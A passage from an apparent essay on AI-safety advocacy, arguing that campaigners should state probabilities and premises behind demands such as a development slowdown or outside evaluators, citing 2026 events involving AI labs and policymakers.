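Some advocates will object that people ignore a warning that comes without a demand. They are partly right, because a minister who hears only that AI progress may accelerate won't know what to do, and in an emergency she may do nothing. But the paragraph above contains a demand. Under these practices, an advocate must show what her demand is based on, but she can still make it as forcefully as she likes.

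Admitting to a 50% chance may weaken her case, at least with some audiences, but a 50% chance of something terrible is still a very strong reason to act. People buy insurance against much less likely disasters.

Events in 2026 suggest that specific demands are more likely to be accepted than general ones. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to let in outside evaluators, while Trump rejected a slowdown. But companies may simply accept the demands that constrain them least, and by November Mowshowitz was complaining that the evaluators weren't getting the same full access as employees. Incidents may also persuade people more than essays do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had already led Altman to say that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

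Forecasts also fail, and an advocate should plan for that. Suppose she tells the public that science requires a slowdown, and 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion. Her opponents will say the science was wrong, and many people will doubt her evidence about cyberattacks too. If she instead gives a probability and names her premises, she can later say which estimate she has lowered and whether she still wants the slowdown.
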